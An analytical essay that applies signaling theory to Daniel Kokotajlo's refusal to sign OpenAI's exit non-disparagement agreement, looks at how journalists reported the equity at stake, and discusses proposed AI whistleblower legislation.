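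All of this depends on education costing the good worker less than the bad one. If it cost both the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it, however expensive the education was.

Kokotajlo's refusal passes this test only if we count psychological burdens as well as money, as Spence did. Losing $1.7 million would hurt an opportunist as much as an honest critic. But signing would be harder for someone with serious worries about OpenAI, who would have to promise never to voice them, than for someone with no such worries, who would give up very little.

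### The separating condition

Four quantities decide whether a departing employee refuses to sign:

- E is the value of the vested equity.
- p is the chance, by the employee's own estimate, that refusing will cost them the equity.
- v is what the freedom to criticize the company is worth to them.
- r is whatever else they gain by refusing, such as fame, a job or money from sympathizers.

If they weigh these like an accountant, they refuse when v + r is greater than pE, the loss they expect on average.

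Two people may both say on leaving that they have lost confidence in the company, one sincerely and the other for attention or advantage. A refusal distinguishes them only if it meets the separating condition, which is that v + r is greater than pE for the sincere person and less than pE for the insincere one.

The table shows when it holds for equity worth $1.7 million. The other values are invented: freedom to criticize the company is worth $2 million to the sincere person and $0.1 million to the insincere one.

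| Chance of losing the equity (p) | Private gains (r) | Expected loss (pE) | Sincere: v + r | Insincere: v + r | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.2 million | $1.70 million | $2.2 million | $0.3 million | Only the sincere |
| 30% | $0.2 million | $0.51 million | $2.2 million | $0.3 million | Only the sincere |
| 30% | $0.5 million | $0.51 million | $2.5 million | $0.6 million | Both |
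| 10% | $0.2 million | $0.17 million | $2.2 million | $0.3 million | Both |

A departing researcher who sees a 30% chance of losing the equity faces an expected loss of $0.51 million. In the table, that is just enough to deter the insincere person from refusing. An extra $0.3 million in private gains would make refusing worthwhile for both the sincere and the insincere person, so an observer would learn nothing from a refusal. If the loss were certain, the private gains would have to exceed $1.6 million to have the same effect.

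A bigger sum does not always make a better signal. With $5 million of equity and a certain loss, the sincere person in the table would sign too. Spence noticed the same problem in his model. If workers could get only one or three units of education, one would be too little to set the good workers apart and three would be too much for anyone to take on. OpenAI's departing employees had a similar problem, because they had to either sign or risk all their equity, and couldn't risk just a tenth of it to make a point.

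The accountant's rule also leaves out risk aversion. Economists often assume that each halving of a person's wealth hurts equally. On that assumption, for a family with $2 million, $1.7 million of it in equity, a 30% chance of losing the equity is as bad as a certain loss of about $0.87 million, well above the expected loss of $0.51 million. Kokotajlo's earning prospects would lower the $0.87 million figure.

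Under the model, a refusal shows only that v + r was greater than pE. That is weaker than what Patel said to Kokotajlo, that avoiding suppression was, as a matter of principle, "worth at least $2 million" to him. If Kokotajlo was sure he would lose the equity, the freedom to speak and any private gains were together worth at least the full sum to him. If he thought the chance was 30%, they need only have been worth about 30% of it.

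### How much a refusal or a signature should change an observer's mind

Few people fit the model exactly. Some sincere people sign because they have sick parents or large mortgages, and an insincere person sometimes refuses out of stubbornness. A more realistic model would include how often each kind of person refuses.

Suppose 2,000 people leave a company saying they have lost confidence in it, and half of them mean it. Suppose also that 5% of the sincere people and 0.5% of the insincere people refuse to sign. These numbers are invented.

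| | Sincere | Insincere | Share who are sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 50 | 5 | 91% |
| Sign | 950 | 995 | 49% |

An observer should think it 50% likely that a given person is sincere before that person decides whether to sign. If the person refuses, the probability rises to about 91%, because sincere people refuse ten times as often as insincere people. A signature lowers it only to about 49%, because nearly everybody signs, so signing is almost no evidence of insincerity.

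Kokotajlo's refusal doesn't show that the hundreds of people who may have signed OpenAI's papers had no real concerns or cared more about money. In this example, 950 of the 1,000 sincere people signed. Some of the actual signers also hadn't noticed the clause or, like Beth Barnes, had assumed that it didn't cover reasonable criticism.

The 91% depends on the ratio between the two refusal rates and on what the observer believed beforehand. An observer who started by thinking only 20% of such leavers were sincere should end at about 71%. If insincere people refused 4% of the time instead of 0.5%, an observer who started at 50% should move only to about 56%.

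Nobody knows the real rates. The employer in Spence's model hires people year after year and sees how they perform, so he can correct his beliefs about what education indicates. The public knew of only one or two refusals at OpenAI and could not check afterwards whether the people who refused had been sincere. Any estimate of the ratio has to come from thinking about who else might have refused, and why.

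### Other reasons to refuse

Kokotajlo may have thought OpenAI was bluffing. In the LessWrong thread started by simeon_c, one commenter thought that taking vested equity from people for refusing to sign "sounds likely to not hold up in court". Someone confident of this would have had a very low p and could have refused at little risk.

Kokotajlo has never said how likely he thought he was to lose his equity. But while the outcome was still open, he described the equity as something he "gave up", and people don't usually write that way about money they expect to keep. His later account to Patel also fits a high probability of loss, although by then he knew the outcome and had a reason to remember the risk as large.

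Believing that OpenAI was bluffing would also have made signing more attractive. Someone who thought the company would never enforce anything could have signed, kept the equity and criticized it anyway, so refusing would have gained them little except a clear conscience. For Kokotajlo to have seen refusal as carrying little risk, but still preferable to signing, he would have to have believed that OpenAI would not cancel the units of someone who refused but might well punish someone who signed and then spoke. This is possible, but nothing he has said suggests he believed it.

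Wealth could also explain a refusal, but it probably doesn't explain Kokotajlo's, because the equity was about 85% of his family's net worth. Someone with $20 million in other savings could lose $1.7 million without changing how they live, whatever they thought of OpenAI. Kokotajlo could expect to earn well in future, which made the loss easier to bear, but so could most of the researchers who signed.

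He might also have hoped to become famous. He did gain a reputation from the refusal, and simeon_c later recalled in *simeon_c's Shortform* that the 85% figure had gone viral several times and made him "a bit of a heroic figure on Twitter". But this happened after the decision, and largely because of other people. In the thread that drew attention to his equity, Kokotajlo gave the percentage only when another participant asked whether he had really avoided signing. Someone who had risked $1.7 million for publicity would probably have announced it himself.

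He did expect some praise from people who worry about AI safety, so r was not zero. Refusing also kept him eligible for jobs that some of those people would deny to anyone who had signed. Most researchers would lose by refusing for this reason, because such jobs would have to be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars more to them than the alternatives. But if AI safety organizations had had a firm rule against hiring signers, ambitious people with no particular concerns would also have had a reason to refuse. Spence described the equivalent in the job market, where everyone gets a qualification because employers expect it, so it no longer distinguishes anybody.

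A grudge is harder to rule out, because it would increase v itself. An employee who had lost an office feud might value the freedom to attack OpenAI as highly as one who feared its technology. Both would refuse, so in the model a refusal doesn't reveal the motive. One piece of evidence against a grudge is that Kokotajlo resigned, whereas OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner. Kokotajlo also wrote on LessWrong that he wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say, and people with a grudge usually are.

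### The proposal to repay him

simeon_c had started the thread by suggesting that people who fund AI safety work should give Kokotajlo money or "social reward" for refusing. simeon_c thought that replacing everything he had lost might be too much to ask of them, but that a partial payment would encourage others to refuse in future. Another participant considered raising "some substantial fraction" of the sum. Kokotajlo told them his family was fine and asked them not to worry.

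The proposal came after he had refused, so it could have influenced him only if he had guessed that someone would make it. He was probably not counting on this, since even the proposal's supporters had to ask him how much money was involved, and they had no fund ready to pay him.

A standing promise of repayment would be different, because later leavers would know about it when they decided. Suppose donors promised to replace 80% of any equity a company canceled. Someone with $1.7 million of equity could then lose only $0.34 million, and at a 30% chance of cancellation the expected loss would be about $0.1 million. The insincere person in the first table, who gains $0.3 million by refusing, would now refuse too.

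The donors would have made it easier for people to speak, but harder for the public to judge who was sincere. That may still be worthwhile. One commenter supported the idea because future employees might be less willing than Kokotajlo to make such a financial sacrifice to stay free to speak, and should not have to. If a departing employee knows that a company has hidden a serious accident, and has documents to prove it, the public needs her information more than it needs proof of her character.

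The commenter who doubted that OpenAI's threat would survive in court preferred to pay for a lawsuit. A ruling against the company would protect every former employee, including those who had never heard of the donors, and would stop OpenAI from keeping canceled equity while somebody else covered the loss. The participant who had offered to raise money agreed that a legal fund was "a marginally better use of funds" but thought both were worth funding. A court victory would have weakened the signal even more than repayment, because it would have brought p close to zero for everyone.

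### Expecting artificial general intelligence soon

Kokotajlo cared less about the money partly because he believed artificial general intelligence (AGI) might come soon. OpenAI itself had warned investors that it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

He has acted on this belief in other ways. In a discussion about bets on AI, he wrote that he valued money before AGI much more than money after it. His family had therefore not paid off its student loans, and instead of paying cash for a car, he had taken the longest loan he could get. He didn't expect to have to pay the loans back. *AGI and the EMH*, an essay on AI and interest rates, recommends roughly this strategy to people who think financial markets are wrong to ignore the possibility of AGI. It advises them to borrow cheaply now and use the money while it is still useful.

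OpenAI equity was a poor asset for someone with these beliefs, because he could sell it only when the company arranged a tender offer. A wait of a year or two should matter more to someone who expects AGI in three years than to someone who expects it in thirty.

But the same beliefs could also make the equity more valuable. OpenAI was one of the companies most likely to build AGI, so if AGI was coming by 2027, OpenAI's units might rise enormously in value. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* disputes the common idea that money will stop mattering. It argues that once AI can do almost any job, people will no longer be able to get ahead by working, while anyone with money will be able to buy as much first-rate work as they can afford. People who own capital by then would keep their advantage permanently.

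Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World...* quotes a line from that argument about a future in which people owe their importance to family history: "oh, my uncle was technical staff at OpenAI". Scott Alexander, who writes the blog and also took part in Kokotajlo's interview with Patel, objected that AI might kill everyone, that governments might tax the new fortunes, or that property might lose its meaning. He also doubted that shares in AI companies were clearly a better investment than an index fund, since the computing revolution had not enriched IBM.

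Kokotajlo's forecasts, reprinted in the NZ Herald, suggest how much depends on this dispute. He thought there was a 50% chance that AGI would arrive by 2027. If his 70% chance of catastrophe applies in that case, there is a 35% chance that AGI arrives by 2027 and ends in catastrophe, a 15% chance that it arrives by 2027 and goes well, and a 50% chance that it arrives later.

The equity is worth $1.7 million if AGI comes later and nothing after a catastrophe. If money is also useless when AGI goes well, Kokotajlo should have valued the equity at $0.85 million when he decided. If a good outcome instead makes the equity worth ten times as much and leaves a dollar as useful as before, he should have valued it at $3.4 million. The gain from a good outcome offsets the loss from a catastrophe if the equity becomes a little more than three times as valuable to him when AGI goes well.

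OpenAI's profit cap made very large gains less likely. The cap covered employees as well as investors, according to a guest interviewed by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization. An employee who expected AGI could still have hoped that OpenAI would lift the cap, but in spring 2024 that would have been a guess.

The larger uncertainty is what Kokotajlo would have wanted the money for. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* accepts that a society with advanced AI could give everyone a comfortable life, so an extra million might add little to a family's well-being, though it might matter a great deal to someone who wanted to influence how that society developed. Kokotajlo told Patel that his forecasts were one reason the money mattered less, so he seems to have been thinking mainly of his family's comfort.

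If so, his forecasts made refusing a smaller sacrifice, and the refusal is weaker evidence of how much he valued free speech than the sum suggests. It is also some evidence that he believed the forecasts, because refusing was a smaller sacrifice for someone who really expected AGI by 2027 than for someone who only said so. Spence's theory requires this kind of difference.

### Signals that nobody intends

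It may seem odd to call Kokotajlo's refusal a signal, since his stated aim was to stay free to speak, not to send a message.

Signaling does not have to be intentional in Spence's theory. He wrote that a student "need not think of himself as signaling". Someone may go to college because graduates earn more, without wondering why employers pay them more. Employers can still learn something from that person's degree, as long as similar people can get one more easily than others can.

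Some people take costly actions to send a message. Greg Colbourn, who worries that AI will soon kill everyone, made a public bet on it. In the discussion of *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn agreed that "the major motivation is signalling". Another participant pointed out that a loan would have done much less for his advocacy. Kokotajlo also once wrote that he had placed several bets on AI timelines, worth about $1,000 in total, to prove that he was serious.

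An observer has to discount a deliberate signal by how much the sender gains from sending it. Colbourn wanted people to notice the bet, and his money partly bought that attention. Kokotajlo put far more at risk in April 2024, but few people knew at first. In the model, his r was smaller, so more of his reason for refusing must have come from v.

This applies to the refusal itself more than to how he later spoke about it, because talking about a sacrifice usually involves much less risk than being willing to make one. When he gave the Times the dollar figure in June, OpenAI had already promised to leave the equity alone, and he was helping to organize a public campaign. He had almost nothing to lose by mentioning the sum, and it helped the campaign, though that does not make the figure false.

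### Sinking costs and tying hands

Political scientists have studied the related problem of how a government can convince a rival that it means what it says. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two methods. A government can sink costs by spending money up front, for example on mobilizing troops. Or it can tie its hands, for example by making a public commitment that its voters will punish it for breaking. A government that ties its hands loses something only if it backs down.

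The used-car dealer's warranty is closer to tying hands, because he pays only if the car turns out to be bad. Kokotajlo's refusal is closer to sinking costs, because under the exit papers he stood to lose the equity whether or not he later criticized OpenAI.

The fit isn't perfect, because he lost nothing on the day he refused. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) added a category for such cases called installment costs, which fall due later whatever the other side does. Quek's example is the upkeep of a military base abroad. Such a signal can be less convincing than money already spent, because the sender may avoid the later payments.

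Kokotajlo could still have changed his mind and asked for a new copy of the release to sign. He left in April, so his 60 days to sign could not have ended before 31 May, about a week after OpenAI promised not to cancel vested units. But he had already told OpenAI that he thought the policy was unethical, and had told LessWrong that he wanted to be free to criticize the company. Going back to sign would have been humiliating, so his statements made it a little harder to change his mind, even if he hadn't made them for that purpose.

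Anyone who signed OpenAI's papers would have risked their equity and a claim for damages each time they criticized the company, so criticism from a signer would itself have been evidence of sincerity. By refusing to sign, Kokotajlo made his later criticism less risky, although he could still have broken his confidentiality obligations. The refusal is a reason to think he was honest in general, but he did not put another $1.7 million at stake each time he made a claim about OpenAI.

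In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff. If they send a costly signal and someone challenges them, they act. By the same reasoning, few people would risk most of their savings for the freedom to speak and then say nothing. Kokotajlo had no definite criticism ready when he refused, but he was speaking publicly within two months. Fearon acknowledged, though, that real leaders sometimes bluff, and he was puzzled that the model's logic doesn't always hold.

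### Sincerity and accuracy

Kokotajlo's refusal is good evidence that he really cared about being free to criticize OpenAI and was not just posing as a critic. The explanations that would most weaken this conclusion are that he knew OpenAI was bluffing or that he expected a reward for refusing, and both fit badly with what he wrote at the time.

The refusal is also evidence, though weaker, that he distrusted OpenAI. Someone who trusted the company would have seen little need to keep the right to criticize it. But his ethical objection to the exit papers would have applied equally at a company he admired, so he could have refused without any worries about AI. His words and actions before leaving are more direct evidence. According to the Times, he told Altman in 2023 that OpenAI should "pivot to safety", and Altman claimed to agree, but not much changed. In his resignation email he wrote that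 the company was "rushing forward regardless and rationalising our actions". The refusal makes it harder to dismiss those words as insincere, but it can't show whether OpenAI deserved his distrust.

Kokotajlo's refusal is very weak evidence that he was good at his job. Spence noted that a signal may be informative about one ability and not another, because how hard it is to send may be related only to the first. An excellent researcher could perhaps refuse a little more easily than a poor one, since she would find new work sooner. But most excellent researchers at OpenAI seem to have signed. Kokotajlo's past forecasts are much better evidence of whether he is a good forecaster.

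The refusal also doesn't show that his forecasts were right. A researcher who is convinced that AGI will arrive by 2027 has the same reasons to refuse whether or not he is correct, so his refusal can't help anyone tell whether the forecast is right.

Kokotajlo's forecasts have changed considerably. Before he joined OpenAI, he predicted that AGI might arrive in 2050, and by June 2024 he thought there was an even chance of it by 2027. When Luisa Rodriguez later interviewed him about *AI 2027*, a scenario he had written about the arrival of superintelligence, his median date for superintelligence had moved from 2027 to 2029, partly because a study suggested that AI coding assistants might be slowing experienced programmers down. He may have been sincere every time, and forecasters should change their minds in response to evidence, but his willingness to risk $1.7 million in 2024 was no reason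 to prefer the date he believed that year.

Sincerity is more useful for judging what Kokotajlo reported about events inside OpenAI, because an honest witness is less likely to invent things, but an honest witness can still be misinformed. He told the Times that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022, that some OpenAI employees believed it contained an unreleased version of GPT-4, and that he had been told a joint safety board had not approved the test. A Microsoft spokesman disputed this at the time, saying the tests had not used any OpenAI model. Even a reader certain of Kokotajlo's honesty would have needed Microsoft's records, or someone who had worked on the test, to find out how much his colleagues knew.

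## How journalists reported the sum

Daniel Kokotajlo gave the first public estimate of what he stood to lose. Shortly before Vox broke the story on 17 May 2024, he wrote in a LessWrong thread that the equity he "gave up" would probably have been about 85% of his family's net worth. He gave no dollar amount and said it was unclear how to value the equity.

In the ninth paragraph of her Vox article, Piper wrote that Kokotajlo had publicly confirmed that he "had to surrender" what would probably have become "a huge sum of money". She gave no percentage or dollar amount for him. Her only dollar estimate was for departing employees in general, whose vested equity was "likely worth millions". She was explaining why former employees kept so quiet, so her readers needed to know that the penalty was large but didn't need his exact figure.

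Christian quoted Piper's passage in *OpenAI Employees Forced to Sign NDA Preventing Them From Ever Criticizing Company*, an article for the news site Futurism, and noticed that Kokotajlo's account seemed to contradict a later statement from OpenAI. The company had told Piper that it had never canceled anyone's vested equity. Both could be true, because Kokotajlo's 60 days to sign had not run out and OpenAI had not yet had occasion to cancel anything. Piper added the company's statement to her article and left "had to surrender" unchanged.

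In *OpenAI Exodus*, a survey of the departures, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Kokotajlo "gave up his equity in OpenAI, constituting 85% of his family's net worth". Kokotajlo had hedged the figure with "probably", "about" and "at least", which Mowshowitz left out.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wrongly applied the penalty to Jan Leike. In *OpenAI Safety Team's Departure is a Fire Alarm* (20 May 2024), it reasoned that anyone who explained why they had left OpenAI was probably giving up millions of dollars. Leike had just explained his reasons on X, so the group concluded that he had "apparently accepted that penalty for the benefit of humanity". Piper had not reported whether Leike signed the exit papers or lost any equity, and Altman had promised two days before the article appeared that OpenAI would not take anyone's vested equity.

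### The New York Times and Lessig

In a New York Times article of 4 June, which the NZ Herald reprinted, Kevin Roose wrote that Kokotajlo's equity was worth roughly $1.7 million, a figure he attributed to Kokotajlo. Roose wrote that this was "the vast majority of his net worth" and that Kokotajlo "was prepared to forfeit all of it".

Roose gave both an amount and a share, though "the vast majority" is vaguer than 85%, and he referred to Kokotajlo's own net worth, while Kokotajlo had referred to his family's. Near the top of the article, Roose introduced him only as a former governance researcher and an organizer of the group of insiders. The passage about his equity comes about three-quarters of the way through, after his forecasts, his dispute with Microsoft and his resignation email. In the next paragraph, Roose added in parentheses that OpenAI claimed it had never clawed back vested equity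 and would not do so. A careful reader could infer that Kokotajlo probably still had his units, but Roose didn't say so.

In the same week, Lawrence Lessig wrote an opinion piece for CNN about his work for former OpenAI employees. He represented ten of them when he wrote it and 15 when he spoke to Gazetteer SF a week later. Gazetteer SF's article followed Roose's closely, repeating "about $1.7 million" and "prepared to forfeit", but it left out how much of Kokotajlo's wealth the equity represented.

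Lessig focused more on whether OpenAI had any right to the money. He told Gazetteer SF that California law treats vested options as wages, which a company can't take back when someone leaves unless that person agrees to new terms allowing it. "I get to walk away with the wages I got," he said. If he was right, the size of the sum made no legal difference. Kokotajlo's units were not options, though, so the argument applies less clearly to his case.

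### How $1.7 million became "millions"

In September 2024, TIME's short profile *Daniel Kokotajlo* put his equity at "approximately $2 million". In April 2025, Patel wrote in his show notes for *2027 Intelligence Explosion* that Kokotajlo had left OpenAI "risking millions in equity". The notes for *Daniel Kokotajlo Forecasts the End of Human Dominance*, a 2025 episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention, state that he "risked millions in stock options". Luisa Rodriguez also spoke of "millions of dollars in equity" when she introduced him on the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025.

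None of them explained why the number had grown. Rounding is the simplest explanation, since $1.7 million is close to $2 million, and people easily turn $2 million into "millions". For example, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) first refers to "nearly $2 million in vested equity" and later describes the threat to Kokotajlo as one of "losing millions".

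Some writers may also have confused Kokotajlo's equity with other people's. Piper and Roose had both used "millions" for departing employees in general, and Roose did so in the sentence just before he mentioned Kokotajlo's $1.7 million.

The equity may also have been worth more by the time Patel wrote his notes, since OpenAI's valuation had risen sharply. But anyone judging Kokotajlo's decision of April 2024 needs the value he had in mind at the time. "Millions" is also a very loose description of that value. A listener might reasonably imagine $10 million, about six times his own estimate.

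Two of the accounts that put the equity at nearly $2 million, the article by Sayidali and colleagues and the case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), are not independent of each other. Karl Koch, one of the article's three authors, founded AIWI, which supports employees of AI companies.

The table compares the main wordings.

| Date | Account | Size of the equity | What he did with it | Where it stands |
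|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 17 May 2024 | Kokotajlo on LessWrong | About 85% of family net worth | "gave up" | Reply in a comment thread |
| 17 May 2024 | Piper | "a huge sum" | "had to surrender" | Ninth paragraph |
| May 2024 | *OpenAI Exodus* | 85% of family net worth | "gave up" | List of departures |
| 4 June 2024 | Roose, in the Times | Roughly $1.7 million, "the vast majority" of net worth | "prepared to forfeit" | Three-quarters of the way through |
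| September 2024 | TIME | About $2 million | "would have cost him" | Second sentence |
| April 2025 | Patel | "millions" | "risking" | Opening of the show notes |
| July 2025 | Your Undivided Attention | "millions" | "risked" | First sentence of the notes |
| October 2025 | 80,000 Hours, audio | "millions" | "giving up" | Spoken introduction |
| October 2025 | 80,000 Hours, website | "millions" | "risking giving up" | Transcript of the introduction |
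| August 2026 | Sayidali and colleagues | "nearly $2 million", later "millions" | "gambled" | First paragraph |

A dollar amount shows how much OpenAI could threaten to take from one researcher, but not how badly he would have missed it. Reporting the loss as a percentage of his savings helps with that, but leaves out whether the savings were large. One LessWrong commenter, checking what Kokotajlo meant, used the example of a family that has $100 and gives up $85, which is also 85% of its net worth.

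Roose gave his readers some idea of both the dollar amount and the percentage. Mowshowitz gave only the percentage, while TIME, Gazetteer SF, Sayidali and colleagues and the three podcast introductions gave only the dollar amount. This was an odd choice for the podcasts, because the percentage would have been more persuasive to a skeptical listener. Many people think AI researchers are rich, so someone who hears that one of them risked "millions" may well assume he had millions more.

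The notes for Your Undivided Attention also called his profit participation units stock options and dated his departure to 2023 instead of 2024, so whoever wrote them probably didn't check the details closely.

### Did he "give up" the equity?

Kokotajlo wrote that he "gave up" the equity just after refusing the terms on which he could keep it, and he seems to have expected OpenAI to cancel it. The phrase fairly described his decision, but it became misleading after OpenAI promised on 23 May not to cancel any vested units, because most readers would think he no longer had his.

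In the audio of her 80,000 Hours introduction, Rodriguez said that refusing to sign "meant giving up millions of dollars in equity". In the transcript on the 80,000 Hours website, refusing "meant risking giving up" the same millions, which makes the loss possible rather than certain. Presumably somebody noticed the mistake and corrected the transcript, but listeners still hear the original.

"Risked" is accurate about the outcome but gives little sense of the odds. People often risk money because they hope to win, and "gambled", which Sayidali and colleagues used, suggests this even more strongly. Kokotajlo has described expecting to end up with less money and a clear conscience. I think Roose's "prepared to forfeit" is the best published wording, because it describes what Kokotajlo was willing to accept without implying that he lost the money or was counting on OpenAI to back down.

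TIME's sentence is harder to follow. It describes the non-disparagement clause he turned down as one "that would have cost him approximately $2 million". This literally means that the clause would have cost him the money, but signing it was the way to keep the money. TIME also wrote that he had put his freedom to speak ahead of "financial gain", but he had already earned the equity, so he was choosing whether to accept a loss.

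None of the wordings in the table explicitly says that Kokotajlo kept his equity. Sayidali and colleagues come closest, writing that the company "backed down in the face of media coverage". Patel's audience could learn from the interview that he kept it, but the discussion of his departure begins almost two and a half hours in. Someone who read only Mowshowitz's sentence, or heard only Rodriguez's introduction, would conclude that he had lost the equity.

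Axios used the same phrase for a different kind of loss in September 2026. In *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, Mills (2026) interviewed Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI. Coxon had worked there for four months, and he told Mills that employees had to stay for six before any of their stock vested.

Coxon lost his stock, as anyone who quits before the vesting date does, and Anthropic did not have to threaten him. Kokotajlo had already earned his equity. OpenAI threatened to take it because he wouldn't promise to keep quiet, but he did not lose it. The phrase "gave up his equity" is therefore partly wrong for both men.

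Mills wrote that the news about the equity "raises the stakes" of Coxon's resignation, but she did not report what the equity would have been worth. Coxon cited it to answer a suspicion about his motives, telling her, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." Mills also reported that he still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer and Anthropic's competitor.

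### When interviewers mentioned the money

The three podcasts in the table introduced Kokotajlo by mentioning the money he had risked. Listeners might not have known him, and his willingness to lose the equity gave them a reason to take seriously his prediction that AI could soon escape human control. Scott Alexander made this reasoning explicit in Patel's interview, calling the attempted sacrifice a sign of honesty.

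Other journalists interviewed Kokotajlo at length without mentioning his equity. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, for example, Goldman (2024) reported his estimate that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on the safety of artificial general intelligence and had only about 16 left. She identified him as a former governance researcher who had joined in 2022 and quit in April 2024. For her readers, his job at OpenAI was better evidence that he could count his former colleagues than his willingness to lose money would have been.

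Coverage of *AI 2027*, the scenario Kokotajlo published in April 2025, was mixed in the same way. Patel's notes mentioned the money. Blaze Media's *‘Permanent dystopia’* (2025), an article about his appearance on Glenn Beck's program, introduced him as a former OpenAI researcher and the head of the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario. The opening paragraph of a New Yorker article that May, which appears in RealClearBooks' *Two Paths for A.I* (2025), says he "quit his job in protest" because he thought OpenAI was unprepared for its own technology, but doesn't mention his equity. On the New York Times podcast Interesting Times, Ross Douthat introduced him by describing his forecast and welcomed him as "herald of the apocalypse".

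By 2026 Kokotajlo was well known for other things. When he appeared on a Lawfare podcast that year, the host, Kevin Frazier, introduced him by his past job at OpenAI and his current one. In July, 80,000 Hours interviewed him again for an episode titled *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Sayidali and colleagues still opened their article with the equity a few weeks later, and a handful of introductions can't show that his forecasts had replaced it as his main credential.

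### The sum in arguments for whistleblower law

Sayidali and colleagues argued for changes to several bills in Congress, including the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. The act would protect employees of AI companies who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security, public health or public safety. Most existing laws protect private-sector workers only if they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and many of the risks that worry AI researchers are not illegal. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes.

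The three authors supported the bills but thought they left gaps, two of which concern Kokotajlo's situation. The bills would stop a company from enforcing a secrecy agreement against a whistleblower, but not from asking employees to sign one. The authors cited a March 2026 government report, which found that sweeping agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they can't be enforced. US securities regulators have dealt with this problem in finance through Rule 21F-17, which makes it illegal for a company to impose a silencing agreement, even if the agreement never silences anyone. One case brought in the 2024 fiscal year ended in an $18 million penalty.

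The authors also worried about equity, because the bills prohibit retaliation but do not state clearly whether canceling someone's equity counts. A court might decide that it does, or might treat the value of equity in a private company as too speculative to compensate. The authors wanted Congress to add one sentence naming equity clawbacks as unlawful retaliation. Press coverage of Kokotajlo's case somewhat supports their worry about valuation, since writers put the same equity at $1.7 million, $2 million and "millions".

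That one sentence might not have helped Kokotajlo. The bills protect people who disclose a danger, but OpenAI threatened his equity because he would not sign a promise, before he had disclosed anything publicly. A ban on imposing such promises, like the one in Rule 21F-17, would have fitted his case better. OpenAI's exit papers also let people give information to government agencies, so by refusing, Kokotajlo mainly protected his freedom to criticize the company in public. His case is stronger evidence that companies can use equity to keep people quiet than it is for any particular clause in the bills.

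Gantt, a Harvard law student, focused on OpenAI's conduct in his post *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*. He wrote that Kokotajlo spoke out even though the company had "initially conditioned his equity", worth about $1.7 million, on a non-disparagement agreement. "Initially" is accurate, since OpenAI later dropped the condition. But the sentence suggests that Kokotajlo risked the money by speaking out, when he had risked it weeks earlier by refusing to sign.

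The whistleblower law firm KKC has suggested that other people made similar choices, writing in *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* that some of its anonymous clients had "refused their vested equity" so that they could speak freely. It gave no names or amounts, so outsiders can't tell whether these people had refused exit papers like OpenAI's, or how much they stood to lose. KKC earns its money representing whistleblowers, so it also has an interest in stronger protections for them.

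### The attention paid to Aschenbrenner

Leopold Aschenbrenner's refusal got far less attention in this coverage. Piper, Roose, TIME and Gazetteer SF did not mention it, and neither did Sayidali and colleagues two years later. The Center for AI Policy listed him among the safety researchers who had left OpenAI, but its argument about lost equity concerned Leike. The main public account of the refusal was Aschenbrenner's own, in his June 2024 interview with Patel.

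That month, Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* about a different document that Aschenbrenner had declined to sign, the letter in which OpenAI employees called on the board to resign after it fired Altman in November 2023. Aschenbrenner agreed that the board should go, but objected that the letter did not ask for its replacement to be independent. He also said there had been pressure to sign. Mowshowitz pointed out that many of the employees who hadn't signed were no longer at OpenAI six months later.

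Aschenbrenner's refusal was harder to report. OpenAI had fired him and accused him of leaking, so any journalist who praised him for turning down the money would also have had to address that dispute. His equity had not vested, which made OpenAI's offer look more like ordinary severance. He also had more newsworthy things to discuss, including what he considered the company's poor security.

Aschenbrenner's case may be closer to what Grassley's bill is meant to cover. The Institute for Law & AI, which supports the bill, says it would protect employees who disclose security weaknesses that could let foreign countries steal an AI model. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI had given him a warning over his memo about poor security. Kokotajlo's story was easier to use in arguing for the bill, because he had resigned by choice and risked equity he already owned.

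## What readers took from the sacrifice

Most people who commented publicly on Kokotajlo's refusal already followed AI closely. They were bloggers, podcasters, a technology reporter and regular commenters on LessWrong, and some knew him or had read his forecasts for years. People who are indifferent to a story also rarely comment on it. The reactions show how a small, well-informed audience reasoned about the money, but they are a poor guide to what ordinary newspaper readers thought.

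### Scott Alexander's reasons for trusting him

In the 2025 interview with Patel, Scott Alexander explained why he had agreed to work on *AI 2027*. He said that people in AI are difficult to trust, since all of them stand to profit from the hype. But Kokotajlo had "attempted to sacrifice millions of dollars in order to say what he believed". Alexander took this as an "incredibly strong sign of honesty and competence" and remembered thinking, "how can I say no to this person?"

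Alexander also had other reasons to join. He had already written a blog post about Kokotajlo's opinions, he admired the rest of the team, and he had long wanted to do more about AI safety than write about it. He might well have joined even if Kokotajlo had never owned any equity. He also had a reason to praise his co-author, since he was speaking on the day they launched *AI 2027*, as part of what he called "pretty deliberate publicity".

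The refusal supports Alexander's conclusion about Kokotajlo's honesty, but risking his equity doesn't show that he is competent. Alexander may have been thinking of how well the refusal turned out. He said OpenAI wasn't prepared for it, and that the scandal ended with the company dropping the restriction. That outcome would show skill if Kokotajlo had planned it, but he told Patel that the refusal was a "leap" that "ended up working out better than I expected". Much of the result was due to Piper's reporting and to OpenAI employees who took his side.

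Earlier in the same conversation, Alexander gave much better evidence of Kokotajlo's competence than his willingness to risk his equity. In 2021, Kokotajlo had published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast of the next five years of AI progress, and Alexander said he had got it "almost exactly right". Kokotajlo thought this was too generous. He said he had got a bunch of things right and a bunch wrong, and that he had deleted the last chapter, about 2027, because he found the events in it too confusing to predict. Anyone can test his judgment by comparing the forecast with what happened.

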